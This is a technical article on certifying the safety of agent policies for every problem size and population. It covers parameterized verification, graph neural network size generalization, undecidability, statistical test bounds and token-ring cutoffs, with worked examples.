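# Certifying Agent Behavior for Every Problem Size and Population

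## What it means to certify a policy for every size

Certifying a policy for every size means proving once that a rule for choosing actions stays safe in every problem of a given kind, however many agents or objects the problem contains. This matters when people develop a system at a small size and then run it at a larger one. For example, engineers may train a neural network to steer four delivery robots and then use it to steer forty, or a protocol designer may test with three computers and ship to thousands. Computer scientists have studied the protocol case since the 1980s as parameterized verification, which means proving a property for every value of a number that the system's description leaves open. Work on learned policies is much newer, and most tools for checking neural networks do not address the problem of certifying them for every size.

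### The statement to prove

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. A neural policy uses a neural network to compute that action. An instance is one specific problem, such as six robots on a particular floor plan, each in a particular starting cell. An instance family is the set of instances the guarantee should cover. It is usually infinite and might consist of, for example, any number of robots on any rectangular floor with room for them. In this example, the size parameter n is the number of robots.

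A policy acts on an environment, and the resulting change determines what the policy observes next. The two form a closed loop, and safety is a property of that loop rather than of the policy's network alone. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still cause an accident, because errors compound over a long run.

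The standard mathematical model of such a loop is a transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which states can follow each state under each action, a set of initial states, and labels recording the basic facts that hold in each state. A behavior is a sequence of states. Once the policy is fixed, only the environment can still vary, and it may allow many different runs from the same initial state.

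Now mark some states as bad, for example those with two robots in one cell. A safety property is a statement that the system never enters a bad state. Write π for the policy, Iₙ for the starting states of size n and Bₙ for the bad states of size n. The goal is:

for all n ≥ 1, all s₀ ∈ Iₙ, every run s₀, s₁, s₂, … under π, and all t ≥ 0: sₜ ∉ Bₙ

For a fixed n, this is an ordinary verification problem. One approach is to compute the reachable states by starting with Iₙ and repeatedly adding every state that one step of the closed loop can produce. The policy is safe at size n if this set never intersects Bₙ. *VESPA* (2026) takes this approach for decision-tree policies, starting from a region of initial states.

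A badly chosen instance family makes the statement false for every policy. For example, if two robots start very close together at full speed, no policy can prevent a crash. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) calls a policy safe in a state if running it from there never leads to failure, and calls a state safe if at least one policy is safe in it. A fault is then a decision that can turn a safe state into an unsafe one, and only faults count against the policy. Iₙ must therefore exclude starting states in which no policy is safe.

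### Agents, objects and time

"Size" covers several kinds of growth, and a proof that copes with one may be useless for another.

Adding agents means running more copies of the policy. Usually each copy comes from one agent template, a description shared by the whole population. If each robot sees only its four nearest neighbors, the network's input stays the same length however many robots there are. But the closed-loop system still grows with the population. If each robot can be in 100 positions, ten robots have 10²⁰ joint positions, and every robot's move changes what others see.

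Adding objects, such as parcels to sort or locations to visit, enlarges the world but leaves a single decision-maker, so there are no interacting copies to reason about. The observation gets longer, though, so the policy must accept inputs of any length.

The formula also requires safety at every time t, however long the run. If an instance has finitely many states, a search that has stopped finding new ones has covered runs of every length. With continuous positions and speeds, the search may never stop finding new states, and the usual remedy is to track a region somewhat larger than the true reachable set. Marzari and colleagues note that this excess grows with the horizon until the region overlaps the bad states, whether or not the real system could reach them. Longer runs can also mean larger inputs, since a transformer that reads its own history gets a longer input at every step.

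### One set of weights for every size

An ordinary feed-forward network cannot run on an instance larger than the one it was built for. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig 2026) defines as having one column per input. If a network is built for three robots with two readings each, its first matrix has six columns. Five robots supply ten numbers, so the last four have no weights.

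Other architectures avoid this by reusing weights. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, describe such a model as a fixed list of parameters that defines a sequence of functions, one for each input size. Graph neural networks (GNNs), the main example here, treat the problem as a graph, with robots or objects as nodes and an edge between any two that affect each other. At each layer, every node performs the same two operations. Aggregation condenses the numbers from the node's neighbors into a list of constant length by summing, averaging or taking the maximum, and combination merges the result with the node's own numbers.

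Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, give a layer small enough to work through by hand. Every node carries two numbers, x and x′. The layer sums these over the node's neighbors to get a and a′, and replaces the node's pair with

ReLU(x + 2x′ − 3a + 4a′ + 5) and ReLU(6x + 7x′ + 8a − 9a′ + 10)

where ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest alone. That makes ten coefficients, whatever the graph. Take a hub joined to two outer nodes, three nodes in all, and set every number to 1. The hub's sums are 2 and 2, and its new pair is (10, 21). Now join the hub to four outer nodes, for a graph of five. The sums are 4 and 4, and the same ten coefficients give (12, 19). An outer node has one neighbor in either graph, so it gets (9, 22) in both.

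The example network stacks two such layers, but one is enough to see the trouble. Its output step adds a node's two numbers and subtracts 2, again with a ReLU. Applied to the hub after a single layer, it gives 29 for the small graph and 29 for the larger one. Here is what happens as the star grows, with a last column for the same layer using the mean in place of the sum:

| Nodes in the star | Hub after the layer (sum) | Output (sum) | Output (mean) |
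|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (10, 21) | 29 | 29 |
| 5 | (12, 19) | 29 | 29 |
| 24 | (31, 0) | 29 | 29 |
| 25 | (32, 0) | 30 | 29 |
| 100 | (107, 0) | 105 | 29 |

The output is constant up to 24 nodes because the hub's first number rises by exactly as much as the second falls. At 24 nodes the second number reaches zero and ReLU keeps it there, so each additional node raises the output by one. Suppose the hub is a robot that drives forward when the output exceeds 29.5, and driving forward is unsafe. Someone who tests every star from 2 to 24 nodes will find no failures, but the policy fails on every larger star.

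*Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* (Levin and Chandrasekaran, 2026) measures this by the largest gap between two functions over all inputs of size at most n. As n grows, the gap may level off or grow without limit. On stars like these, the gap between the sum network and the constant 29 is zero up to 24 nodes, then grows without limit.

Averaging fixes this example but discards the number of neighbors. A hub that receives only the mean of identical neighbors gets the same input from two of them as from two hundred, so it cannot follow a rule such as "enter the aisle only if fewer than four robots are in it". Attention, the aggregation step in transformers, is closer to the mean. It scores each item, converts the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and takes the average weighted by those shares, so it too runs on any number of items with the same learned weights. These choices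 let a policy run at a new size, so we can ask whether it is safe there, but they do not make it safe.

### What verification of neural networks proves today

The mature methods prove something narrower. In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues define a step-wise problem as a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, where the task is to show that no input in X produces an output in Y. Their example is a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains every sensor reading within a small distance of the true one, and Y contains the outputs that rank "forward" highest. A proof means that no noise of that magnitude can make the robot drive into the obstacle.

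Some solvers search for a violating input by logical constraint solving, and others propagate bounds on the input through the network layer by layer. The exact problem is NP-hard, so the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. These tools still work well on small policies, but the result covers only one decision of one network with a fixed number of inputs and leaves out the environment.

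Multi-step verification includes the environment and checks whole runs, but it is far less developed. Only three entries in the survey's table of tools are multi-step, and there are no standard benchmarks for this kind of verification. The benchmarks the survey reports cover sensor noise on fully connected networks, for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance and balancing a pole on a cart. The survey lists systems of several learning agents among the open challenges, and its formal definition for them assumes a team with a given number of members. Marzari and colleagues consider it an open question whether checking each member separately is enough to ensure that the team is safe.

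A GNN's weights do not depend on the graph, but in current practice verifying the network on one graph does not verify it for other sizes. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) verify networks that predict voltages and flows in electricity grids. Their method takes the set of all values that the nodes and edges might have within a given margin of error and propagates it through the layers, exactly where the computation is linear and with some over-approximation at each ReLU. The guarantee is defined for a fixed graph, so one obtained on their 24-bus test grid does not extend to the 39-bus or 118-bus grid. Sälzer and colleagues do let the graph vary, and ask whether a network's answer is correct at a node of any graph. Their question covers all sizes, but it concerns a single answer rather than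 a policy acting in a closed loop.

### Why counting upward never ends

Checking a policy one size at a time cannot certify it for every size. If every agent has finitely many states, an exhaustive search can settle each size n. But as *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) explains, any amount of checking covers only finitely many values of n, and the claim is about all of them. Checking n = 1, then 2, then 3 eventually finds an unsafe size if one exists. Otherwise it runs forever, and its output at any point is the same as that of a search about to find a bug at the next size. Each added agent also multiplies the number of joint states, so the checks require more and more computation.

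Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986, in "Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems", that no general algorithm can read an agent template and answer for all n at once. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) summarizes their result as showing that verification for an arbitrary number of processes is undecidable even when each process is a finite-state machine. Undecidable means that any algorithm must, on some inputs, give a wrong answer or none.

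Esparza sketches a proof of this kind using a Turing machine, the idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can tell in every case whether such a machine will ever accept its input. The proof simulates the machine with a line of processes, each representing one cell of the tape. Each process stores only a finite amount of information: the symbol in its cell, whether the machine's reading head is there, and if so what state the machine is in. Neighbors exchange messages to move the head along. The bad state is the one in which the machine has accepted. If the machine accepts, it does so after using some finite number N of cells, so a line of N processes reaches the bad state. If it never accepts, no line of any length reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for all sizes would therefore decide whether Turing machines accept. The difficulty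 comes entirely from having no limit on the number of processes, since each one is simple.

*Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) reports that the problem remains undecidable even for constant-size processes that pass a single token around a ring. There are positive results for tokens that carry no value, but Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues report in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* that decidability in one-way rings is lost when the token can carry a value.

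The theorem rules out a single method that works for all systems. It does not make any particular system unprovable, and it leaves room for methods that handle restricted classes or need a human to supply the key idea. The Turing machine argument requires processes that can distinguish their left neighbor from their right. If the agents are instead anonymous and any agent can communicate with any other, safety for all sizes becomes decidable. However, for agents that communicate by broadcast, Esparza reports a worst-case running time that grows faster than every primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials. Other classes of systems have a cutoff, a size beyond which nothing new can go wrong. Some cases involving neural networks are also undecidable.

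### Staying safe and getting somewhere

A robot that never moves never collides. Safety properties say nothing about whether the policy accomplishes its task, and for that one needs a different statement: that every run eventually reaches a goal state. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate the difference with an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and must at some point visit the break room. A finite recording can prove that the robot broke the first rule, by showing the moment it went in. No finite recording can prove that it broke the second, because it might still go to the break room later. (With a deadline, "within 100 steps", the second rule becomes a safety property too, but a deadline that suits five rooms will be wrong for five hundred.)

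Safety and goal-reaching require different proofs. To prove safety, it is enough to find a set of states that contains every starting state and no bad state, and that the system cannot leave. Proving that the goal is reached usually requires a quantity that falls every step or every few steps and cannot fall forever, such as the number of undelivered parcels. Some methods prove both, notably in generalized planning, where a single plan must solve every instance of a domain and avoiding bad states is not enough. Decidability across all sizes can also differ between the two kinds of property. According to Bloem and colleagues, when agents communicate by broadcast, safety is decidable, but properties about what must keep happening, such as visiting a certain state infinitely often, are undecidable. When agents communicate in pairs, both are decidable.

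## What tests and statistics say about sizes that were never tested

Most of what researchers know about learned policies at large sizes comes from training them on small instances, running them on larger and larger ones, and recording how often they succeed. These experiments can expose failures that small tests missed. If no failures appear, researchers can use statistics to bound the failure rate, but only for the kinds of instance they sampled.

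### Success rates as instances grow

*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) measured how success varies with size, meaning the number of objects, in nine planning domains. A domain fixes the types of object and the possible actions, and each instance adds particular objects, a starting state and a goal. In Blocksworld the policy rearranges stacks of blocks, in Childsnack it makes and serves sandwiches, and in Visitall it must visit every cell of a grid.

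Each policy was a GNN that learned from a conventional planner's optimal plans to estimate how far a state is from the goal. It chose the action that led to the state with the lowest estimate. In most domains, the training instances had 8 to 15 objects.

Training passes over the data 100 times and produces a slightly different network after each pass, so one of them has to be chosen. The usual method is to compare them on a fixed validation set of slightly larger instances, here mostly 16 to 18 objects, and keep the network that has the smallest prediction error or solves the most instances. Gros and colleagues proposed a validation set that grows. It starts one object above the largest training size and adds ten random instances at each size until the policy solves fewer than 30% of the instances at that size. The network with the highest sum of success rates over all these sizes is kept.

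The final evaluation used newly generated instances at every possible size. At each size, instances were added until there was 90% confidence that the measured success rate was within 5 percentage points of the true one. The evaluation stopped when the rate had been below 30% at two sizes in a row. The table gives the largest size each policy reached before that happened.

| Domain | Training sizes | Chosen by prediction error | Chosen by instances solved, fixed set | Chosen by growing set |
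|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 7–14 | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 8–15 | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Satellite | 8–15 | 25 | 27 | 32 |
| Transport | 8–15 | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Childsnack | 8–15 | 67 | 54 | 95 |
| Rovers | 10–17 | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Gripper | 8–15 | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Visitall | 4–49 | 64 | 196 | 484 |
| Logistics | 8–15 | 13 | 15 | 29 |

(The Ferry figure of 148 is a minimum, because the researchers ended that evaluation at size 150 with the success rate still steady.)

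The three policies in each row come from the same training process and differ only in which network the researchers kept. In Blocksworld, the network that solved the most instances with 15 to 17 blocks lasted only to size 24, while another reached size 59. Good results just above the training sizes are therefore weak evidence about sizes three or four times larger. In Rovers and Logistics, the networks with the smallest prediction error fell below 30% at sizes in their training data.

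These figures measure whether the policy reaches its goal within a time limit, not whether it stays safe. The limit grows by only one step per object, but moving a block takes two actions, so some of the decline may come from longer tasks rather than worse decisions.

Newer policies work at larger sizes. Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up also called *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, trained networks to score actions directly and penalized them for rating other actions as good as the planner's choice. Their best policies reached the evaluation's upper limit of 100 objects, or 1,000 in Visitall, in eight of ten domains. The policies stopped at 55 in Blocksworld and at 62 in Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles. Reaching the limit means only that the success rate never fell below 30% up to that size, and the evaluation did not test larger sizes. Without the penalty,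 the networks still predicted the planner's costs accurately on the training data, with an average error of about half an action for one architecture. Yet that architecture's policy got no further than size 5 in Blocksworld, because it scored every action nearly the same and chose almost at random.

### Same size, different instances

Even at a fixed size, a success rate depends on how the testers generate instances. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) tested a GNN and a program written by a language model as policies for the Satellite domain, where satellites must power up instruments and take images. On ordinary instances with 10 to 100 objects, both solved between 80% and 100%. On instances of the same sizes where every satellite started with an instrument already switched on, the GNN still solved nearly all of them, but the program's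 success rate dropped sharply. The program had a bug that could make it fail whenever an instrument was on at the start, and none of the instances used to develop it started that way.

The choice of instances can also make a policy look better than it is. The same researchers asked two small language models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, to plan deliveries in the Transport domain. On general instances, both models' success rates fell quickly toward zero as the number of objects grew. When every instance had a single package to deliver one or two roads away, with a vehicle already beside it, GPT-5.4-mini solved more than 75% at every size. Those instances contain up to 100 objects, but each can be solved in three or four actions. A graph of success against size would make the model look capable of solving large problems, even though only the number of irrelevant objects had grown.

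### More agents than in training

Other experiments add agents instead of objects. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a policy trained with four robots kept a high success rate with up to eight. Its success rate fell more steeply beyond ten robots, and it failed completely at eighteen.

*Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026) measures safety directly, as the collision rate among simulated robots. Each robot observes only its nearest neighbor, and the robots exchange learned messages. Training used four robots. The collision rate was 3% with four robots and 6% with eight, averaged over ten test scenarios and four random seeds. These figures are rough because there were so few scenarios. A version without messages collided in 69% of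 cases with four robots and 47% with eight, so the collision rate can rise or fall as the population grows.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) has the largest jump in population from training to testing. Choe trained a policy on small maps with at most 140 agents and ran it with up to 20,000. Agents receive a new destination whenever they reach the old one, and Choe measured how many destinations they reached per time step. On each of six large maps with 10,000 agents, the policy matched or came close to the best competing method. At extreme densities, its performance "declines abruptly". Choe suspects that agents competing for the same cells then form groups that span much of the map and are too large for the policy to coordinate with its fixed amount of computation.

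None of these 20,000 agents collides, because the simulator cancels any move that would put two agents in one cell or make them swap places. The experiment therefore shows that the policy stays efficient at over a hundred times the training population, but not how it would behave if the simulator allowed those moves.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a policy passes every test. Let p be the true fraction of instances on which it fails, for instances drawn at random from some distribution. The chance that N independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

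(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 and the bound is 0.46%.

A failure rate of 0.3% may still be too high, because a warehouse that runs 1,000 such episodes a day would have about three failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. The formula also no longer applies if engineers fit the policy to the tests, for example by retraining after each failure and rerunning the same 1,000 instances until all of them pass.

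The main difficulty for guarantees across sizes is that p is an average over the distribution. Suppose the testers draw sizes evenly from 1 to 50. A policy that fails on 15% of instances at size 50 and never fails at any other size has an overall failure rate of 0.3%, just within the bound on p. Only about 20 of the 1,000 tests had size 50, and 20 tests without a failure give a bound of roughly 15% on the failure rate at that size. The tests give no bound for size 51 because none of them had that size.

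Even tests that sample from all sizes can miss a policy that fails on every large instance. No probability distribution gives every whole number the same weight, so very large sizes have to be rare. If testers pick size 1 with probability 1/2, size 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time, sizes of 10 and above have a total probability of 1/512. A policy that fails on every instance of size 10 or more then has a failure rate of only 0.2%, and about a one in seven chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a run. A different distribution moves the problem to larger sizes. For any positive bound on the failure rate, however small, there is a size beyond which the policy could fail every time and still meet the bound.

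### RNN-ProVe

Some probabilistic methods analyze the network's internals instead of only counting outcomes. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents one called RNN-ProVe. It applies to recurrent networks, which keep a memory between steps as a list of numbers called the hidden state. Given the same observation, a robot with such a network may turn left or drive into a wall, depending on what it remembers. For one fixed situation, RNN-ProVe estimates the share of possible hidden states that would lead the policy to choose an undesired action.

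Most combinations of numbers could never arise as the policy's memory, or hidden state. RNN-ProVe therefore records the hidden states that occur in each situation during training and uses these records to train a second network to separate feasible hidden states from infeasible ones. It then draws random hidden states, discards those the second network classifies as infeasible, and counts how often the policy misbehaves on the rest.

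The user chooses an error ε and a confidence 1 − δ, and the estimate should be within ε of the true value with at least that probability. The three parts of the error are the second network's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement, and the sampling error of the final count. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the sampling error below ε′ with failure probability δ′ takes ln(2/δ′)/(2ε′²) samples. Marzari and Marchesini's example uses ε = 5% and 99.9% confidence. The second network is wrong 1% of the time, which leaves 2% for each of the other two parts, and each of those takes about 10,400 samples.

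They tested the method on robots that navigate grids with obstacles, where an undesired action is one that leads to a collision. With a million random hidden states and 99% confidence, the estimated share of violations was 1.42% on a 4×4 grid (ε = 1.0%), 13.37% on an 8×8 grid (ε = 1.05%) and 0.79% on a 16×16 grid (ε = 2.61%). The calculation took a few hundredths of a second. A slower method that bounds the network's outputs gave similar values on the two smaller grids but did not finish within its 45-minute limit on the largest. Without the feasibility check, the 4×4 estimate rose to 23.87%, mostly because of hidden states that no robot could have.

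Each grid size had its own trained policies, so the results for the three sizes do not show how one policy behaves as its grid grows. On the 16×16 grid the error is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 3.4%. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations require very many samples. Estimating any rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million samples by Hoeffding's inequality, but 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to bound the rate at 0.1% with the same confidence.

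The multi-agent version covers a task in which two robots must push a box together. The worse robot's estimated violation share was 1.18% on a 10×10 grid and 1.73% on a 20×20 grid. As teams grow, the worst agent's share becomes a poorer measure of how often the team as a whole errs. If each of 100 agents independently errs 1% of the time, the chance that at least one errs is 63%.

### When large populations become predictable

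Large sizes are the hardest to cover with statistical tests, but mean-field reasoning becomes more accurate as the population grows. It tracks the share of agents in each state instead of following every agent. Suppose the agents are interchangeable, each reacts only to its own state and the current shares, and each makes its own independent random choices. Then, over any fixed number of steps, the shares approach a deterministic limit as the population size n grows, for the same reason that the share of heads in many coin flips approaches one half.

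Take a warehouse whose main aisle jams if 40% or more of the robots are in it. At each step, a robot in the aisle leaves with probability 0.5. A robot outside enters with probability 0.3(1 − x), where x is the share already inside. In the limit of infinitely many robots, the next share is

0.5x + 0.3(1 − x)²

If the aisle starts empty, this gives 0.3, then 0.297, and settles near 0.297. A finite fleet fluctuates around these values, so it might jam even though an infinite fleet never does.

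Hoeffding's inequality bounds the risk. In the first step each robot enters independently with probability 0.3, so a jam requires the share to exceed its expected value by 0.1. The probability of this is at most exp(−2n(0.1)²), which is exp(−0.02n). (The factor of 2 in RNN-ProVe's formula disappears because only deviations upward matter.) The exact probability comes from adding up the chances of each possible number of robots in the aisle:

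| Robots (n) | Hoeffding's bound | Exact probability of a jam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.00005 | 0.000001 |

The bound keeps falling as n grows, so one calculation covers infinitely many sizes. Suppose the highest acceptable jam probability in this step is 0.0001. Hoeffding's bound guarantees that for every n from 461 up, and a computer can calculate the exact probability for each of the 460 smaller fleets, which settles the question for every n. The requirement holds from about 310 robots upward and fails for small fleets, since a single robot in the aisle is already half of a fleet of two. A much weaker limit of 0.51 holds at every size. Hoeffding's bound proves this for 34 robots or more, and the exact probabilities for the 33 smaller fleets peak at n = 2.

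This argument covers one step. After that, the robots' positions are no longer independent, because all of them have reacted to the same crowding. The calculation can still continue if, given the current positions, the robots make their next choices independently. From any share below 0.4, the expected next share is at most 0.308, so with 500 robots the chance of jamming in the next step is at most about 0.0002. Over 100 steps these chances add up to at most about 2%. After roughly 5,000 steps the sum exceeds 1, so the bound cannot show that the aisle never jams. Marzari and colleagues list the accumulation of risk over long runs among the open problems in verifying policies.

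Mean-field limits also miss bad events that involve only a few agents. If two robots out of n collide, the share of colliding robots is 2/n, which goes to zero as n grows. A fleet can follow its predicted shares almost exactly and still have more collisions as it grows.

The calculation assumes that the robots choose independently, but copies of one neural policy may not. If the policy is deterministic, any two robots that receive the same observation take the same action. Suppose all the robots react to one traffic signal, which sends them all into the aisle with probability 0.3 and otherwise keeps them all out. Each robot still enters with probability 0.3, as before, but the fleet enters together or not at all, so the probability of a jam is 0.3 whether there are ten robots or ten thousand. Even if the signal misdirects the fleet only 1% of the time, the probability of a jam cannot fall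 below 1%, however large the fleet is.

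## Cutoffs: when checking small systems settles all larger ones

Once someone has proved that c is a cutoff, so that nothing new can go wrong beyond it, a program can establish safety for every size by checking sizes 1 to c. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, define the term for a whole class of systems at once. The class fixes which agent templates are allowed, how the agents are connected and which properties one may ask about. A number c is a cutoff for the class if, for every template P and every property φ in it,

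P satisfies φ at every size up to c ⟺ P satisfies φ at every size

The words "for every template" matter because a suitable c always exists for one template and one property. It is 1 if the property holds at every size, and otherwise the first size at which the property fails. But nobody can name that number without already knowing whether the property holds at every size. A cutoff for a class is useful because it is known before anyone looks at the template. The star network in the first section behaved well up to 24 nodes and failed from 25 onward, so a class containing it cannot have a cutoff below 25.

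If a class has a known cutoff and each system in it has finitely many states, a program can decide safety for all sizes. So a class for which this problem is undecidable has no cutoff.

The usual proof supposes that a system of n agents, with n greater than c, has a run that ends in a bad state. It then turns that run into a run of c agents that also ends in a bad state. To do this, it uses a simulation, which pairs states of the large system with states of the small one. The simulation pairs the two starting states, and it never pairs a bad state with one that isn't bad. Whenever the large system takes a step from a paired state, the small one must be able to reach a matching state in zero or more steps. Following the bad run step by step then produces a bad run of the small system. So if sizes up to c have no bad run, larger sizes have none either.

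People do this part once, on paper, for the whole class. A model checker (a program that searches all reachable states) then checks each new template at the sizes up to c.

### Token rings

In 1995, Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi published a well-known set of cutoffs for processes arranged in a ring. Namjoshi's *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem* (1998) gives the proofs in full.

In their model, n copies of one template form a one-way ring and share a single token, which carries no data. An arbitrary process starts with the token. Only some of a process's moves require it. The process holding the token must eventually send it to the next process in the ring, which receives it in the same step. Apart from this shared step, processes move one at a time, in any order.

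The cutoff depends on how many processes the property mentions at once:

| The property is about | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| each single process | a process that wants the token eventually gets it | 2 |
| each process and its next neighbor | two neighbors never eat at the same time | 3 |
| every pair of processes | no two processes are in the critical section together | 4 |
| each pair of neighbors plus any third process | processes take turns in ring order | 5 |

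By the theorem, checking a ring of c processes gives the same result as checking any larger ring. Rings with fewer than c processes need to be checked separately.

The cutoff of 4 comes from watching only two processes in a large ring. The others form two stretches, one on each side. The watched processes can detect only that the token enters a stretch at one end and later leaves at the other, which happens whether the stretch has one process or fifty. The token carries no information about where it has been, the property doesn't depend on how long it was away, and no stretch can keep it forever. An empty stretch is different because the token passes directly between the watched processes, so there is no moment when neither has it. A ring of four has room for the two watched processes and one process in each stretch.

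Namjoshi's reduction theorem makes this exact. Two rings satisfy the same properties of the watched processes if the same stretches between them are empty in both rings. Because a ring looks the same from every position, it is enough to consider pairs that include process 0. In a ring of n processes, the pair (0, 1) corresponds to (0, 1) in the ring of four, the pair (0, n − 1) corresponds to (0, 3), and every other pair corresponds to (0, 2).

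Aminof and colleagues extend the argument to properties about every choice of k processes. For rings, the cutoff is 2k, which counts the k chosen processes and one more for each possible gap between them. In a clique, where any process can pass the token to any other, one process can represent all those not chosen, so the cutoff is k + 1. Both cutoffs assume that the token keeps returning to every process. The ring cutoff can fail for properties that only require some choice of processes to exist. One such property is that a ring has two processes such that every process is one of them or next to one of them. This property mentions three processes, so 2k would be 6, but it holds in a ring of six and fails in a ring of seven, because two processes and their neighbors total at most six.

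Temporal logic usually has a "next" operator, for what holds after exactly one more step, but all these results exclude it. Properties can still be written with the operators for what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. With "next", one can also write the property that a process which has just sent the token can have it back within k steps. In a ring of n processes that can pass the token on immediately, the token needs at least n − 1 more steps to return, so the property is true for rings of up to k + 1 processes and false for all larger ones. Since k can be any number, no cutoff could cover every such property. Without "next", the theorem doesn't cover deadlines counted in steps, such as "within 100 steps".

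### A shared aisle, worked through

Suppose warehouse robots share an aisle that has room for only one of them, and they pass a token around a ring to decide who may enter. Each robot has three local states: outside (without the token), ready (with the token) and in the aisle (with the token). It has four moves:

- outside → ready, on receiving the token
- ready → in the aisle
- ready → outside, sending the token on without using the aisle
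- in the aisle → outside, sending the token on

The property is that no two robots are ever in the aisle together. It concerns every pair of robots, so the cutoff is 4. A single robot satisfies it trivially, which leaves sizes 2, 3 and 4 to check. With n robots there is one starting state, in which no robot has the token yet. In every other reachable state, one robot has the token and is either ready or in the aisle, while the rest are outside. That gives 2n + 1 states, which is 5 for two robots, 7 for three and 9 for four. None of these 21 states has two robots in the aisle, so by the theorem the design is safe for every number of robots.

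In this design a person can see the reason directly, since only the robot with the token is ever in the aisle. The next design is less obvious. To save time, a robot now sends the token on as it enters the aisle, and it must leave the aisle by the time the token comes back:

- outside → ready, on receiving the token
- ready → in the aisle, sending the token on
- in the aisle → outside, at any time
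- in the aisle → ready, leaving the aisle as it receives the token

With two robots this is safe because, once the token is in play, one of them always has it, and the robot with the token is never in the aisle. With three robots, the first can enter and pass the token to the second, which can then enter and pass it to the third. If the first robot is slow to leave, two robots are now in the aisle, a failure that tests with only two robots would miss. The same failure can happen with four robots, so by the theorem it can happen in every larger ring.

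### What the token must not carry

The guarantee depends on the token being blank. Namjoshi proves that if the token can carry a single bit, verification for all ring sizes becomes undecidable. The proof works like the Turing machine argument in the first section, but the ring simulates a machine with two counters instead of a tape. Each process stores one bit per counter, and a counter's value is how many of its bits are set, so a larger ring can count higher. To add one to a counter, the process that runs the program sends an "increment" message around the ring, and the first process whose bit for that counter is unset sets it.

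Aminof and colleagues obtain the same result with a blank token in a two-way ring, if processes can choose which way to send it and which side to accept it from. The direction then serves as the message. Their cutoffs still hold under several relaxations of the model, including a token that carries a value, as long as a process can never control which value or direction comes next. In *Model Checking Parameterised Multi-Token Systems via the Composition Method*, Aminof and Rubin (2016) later proved decidability for systems with several value-carrying tokens, under two constraints on the processes.

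### Crowds that meet in pairs

*Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (Horn and Sangnier, 2020) uses a different model, which Steven German and Prasad Sistla introduced in 1992. In this model, which has no ring or token, any two agents can meet in a rendezvous, where both change their local states at the same time according to a fixed list of rules.

Because the agents are identical and have no names, counter abstraction records only how many are in each local state. For 100 agents with three local states each, this reduces about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint states to 5,151 combinations of counts. The counts are still enough to check properties such as "some agent is in state s".

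Counting alone does not cover every n, because the counts have no upper limit. But in this model an extra agent never prevents two others from meeting. If n agents can bring one of them into a bad state, n + 1 agents can do the same while the extra one takes no part. So a system that is unsafe at one size is unsafe at every larger size.

The smallest unsafe number of agents can be very large. For example, a template might have twelve local states: levels 1 to 11 and "out". Every agent starts at level 1. When two agents at the same level meet, one goes up a level and the other drops out, as in a knockout tournament. Reaching level 2 takes two agents, level 3 takes four, and level 11 takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If level 11 is the bad state, the system is safe with 1,023 agents and unsafe with 1,024. Adding levels raises this number without limit, so no single cutoff works for all templates of this kind.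 According to Aminof and colleagues, German and Sistla's cutoffs depend on both the template and the property.

A class without a cutoff can still be decidable. Here, a program can quickly decide whether some crowd, however large, can get an agent into a given state. The program keeps a list of local states, which at first contains only the starting state. Whenever a rule applies to two states on the list, the program adds the two resulting states. When nothing new appears, the list is complete, because a large enough crowd can put as many agents as needed into every state on it. For the tournament, the list reaches level 11 after ten rounds, without simulating any matches among 1,024 agents.

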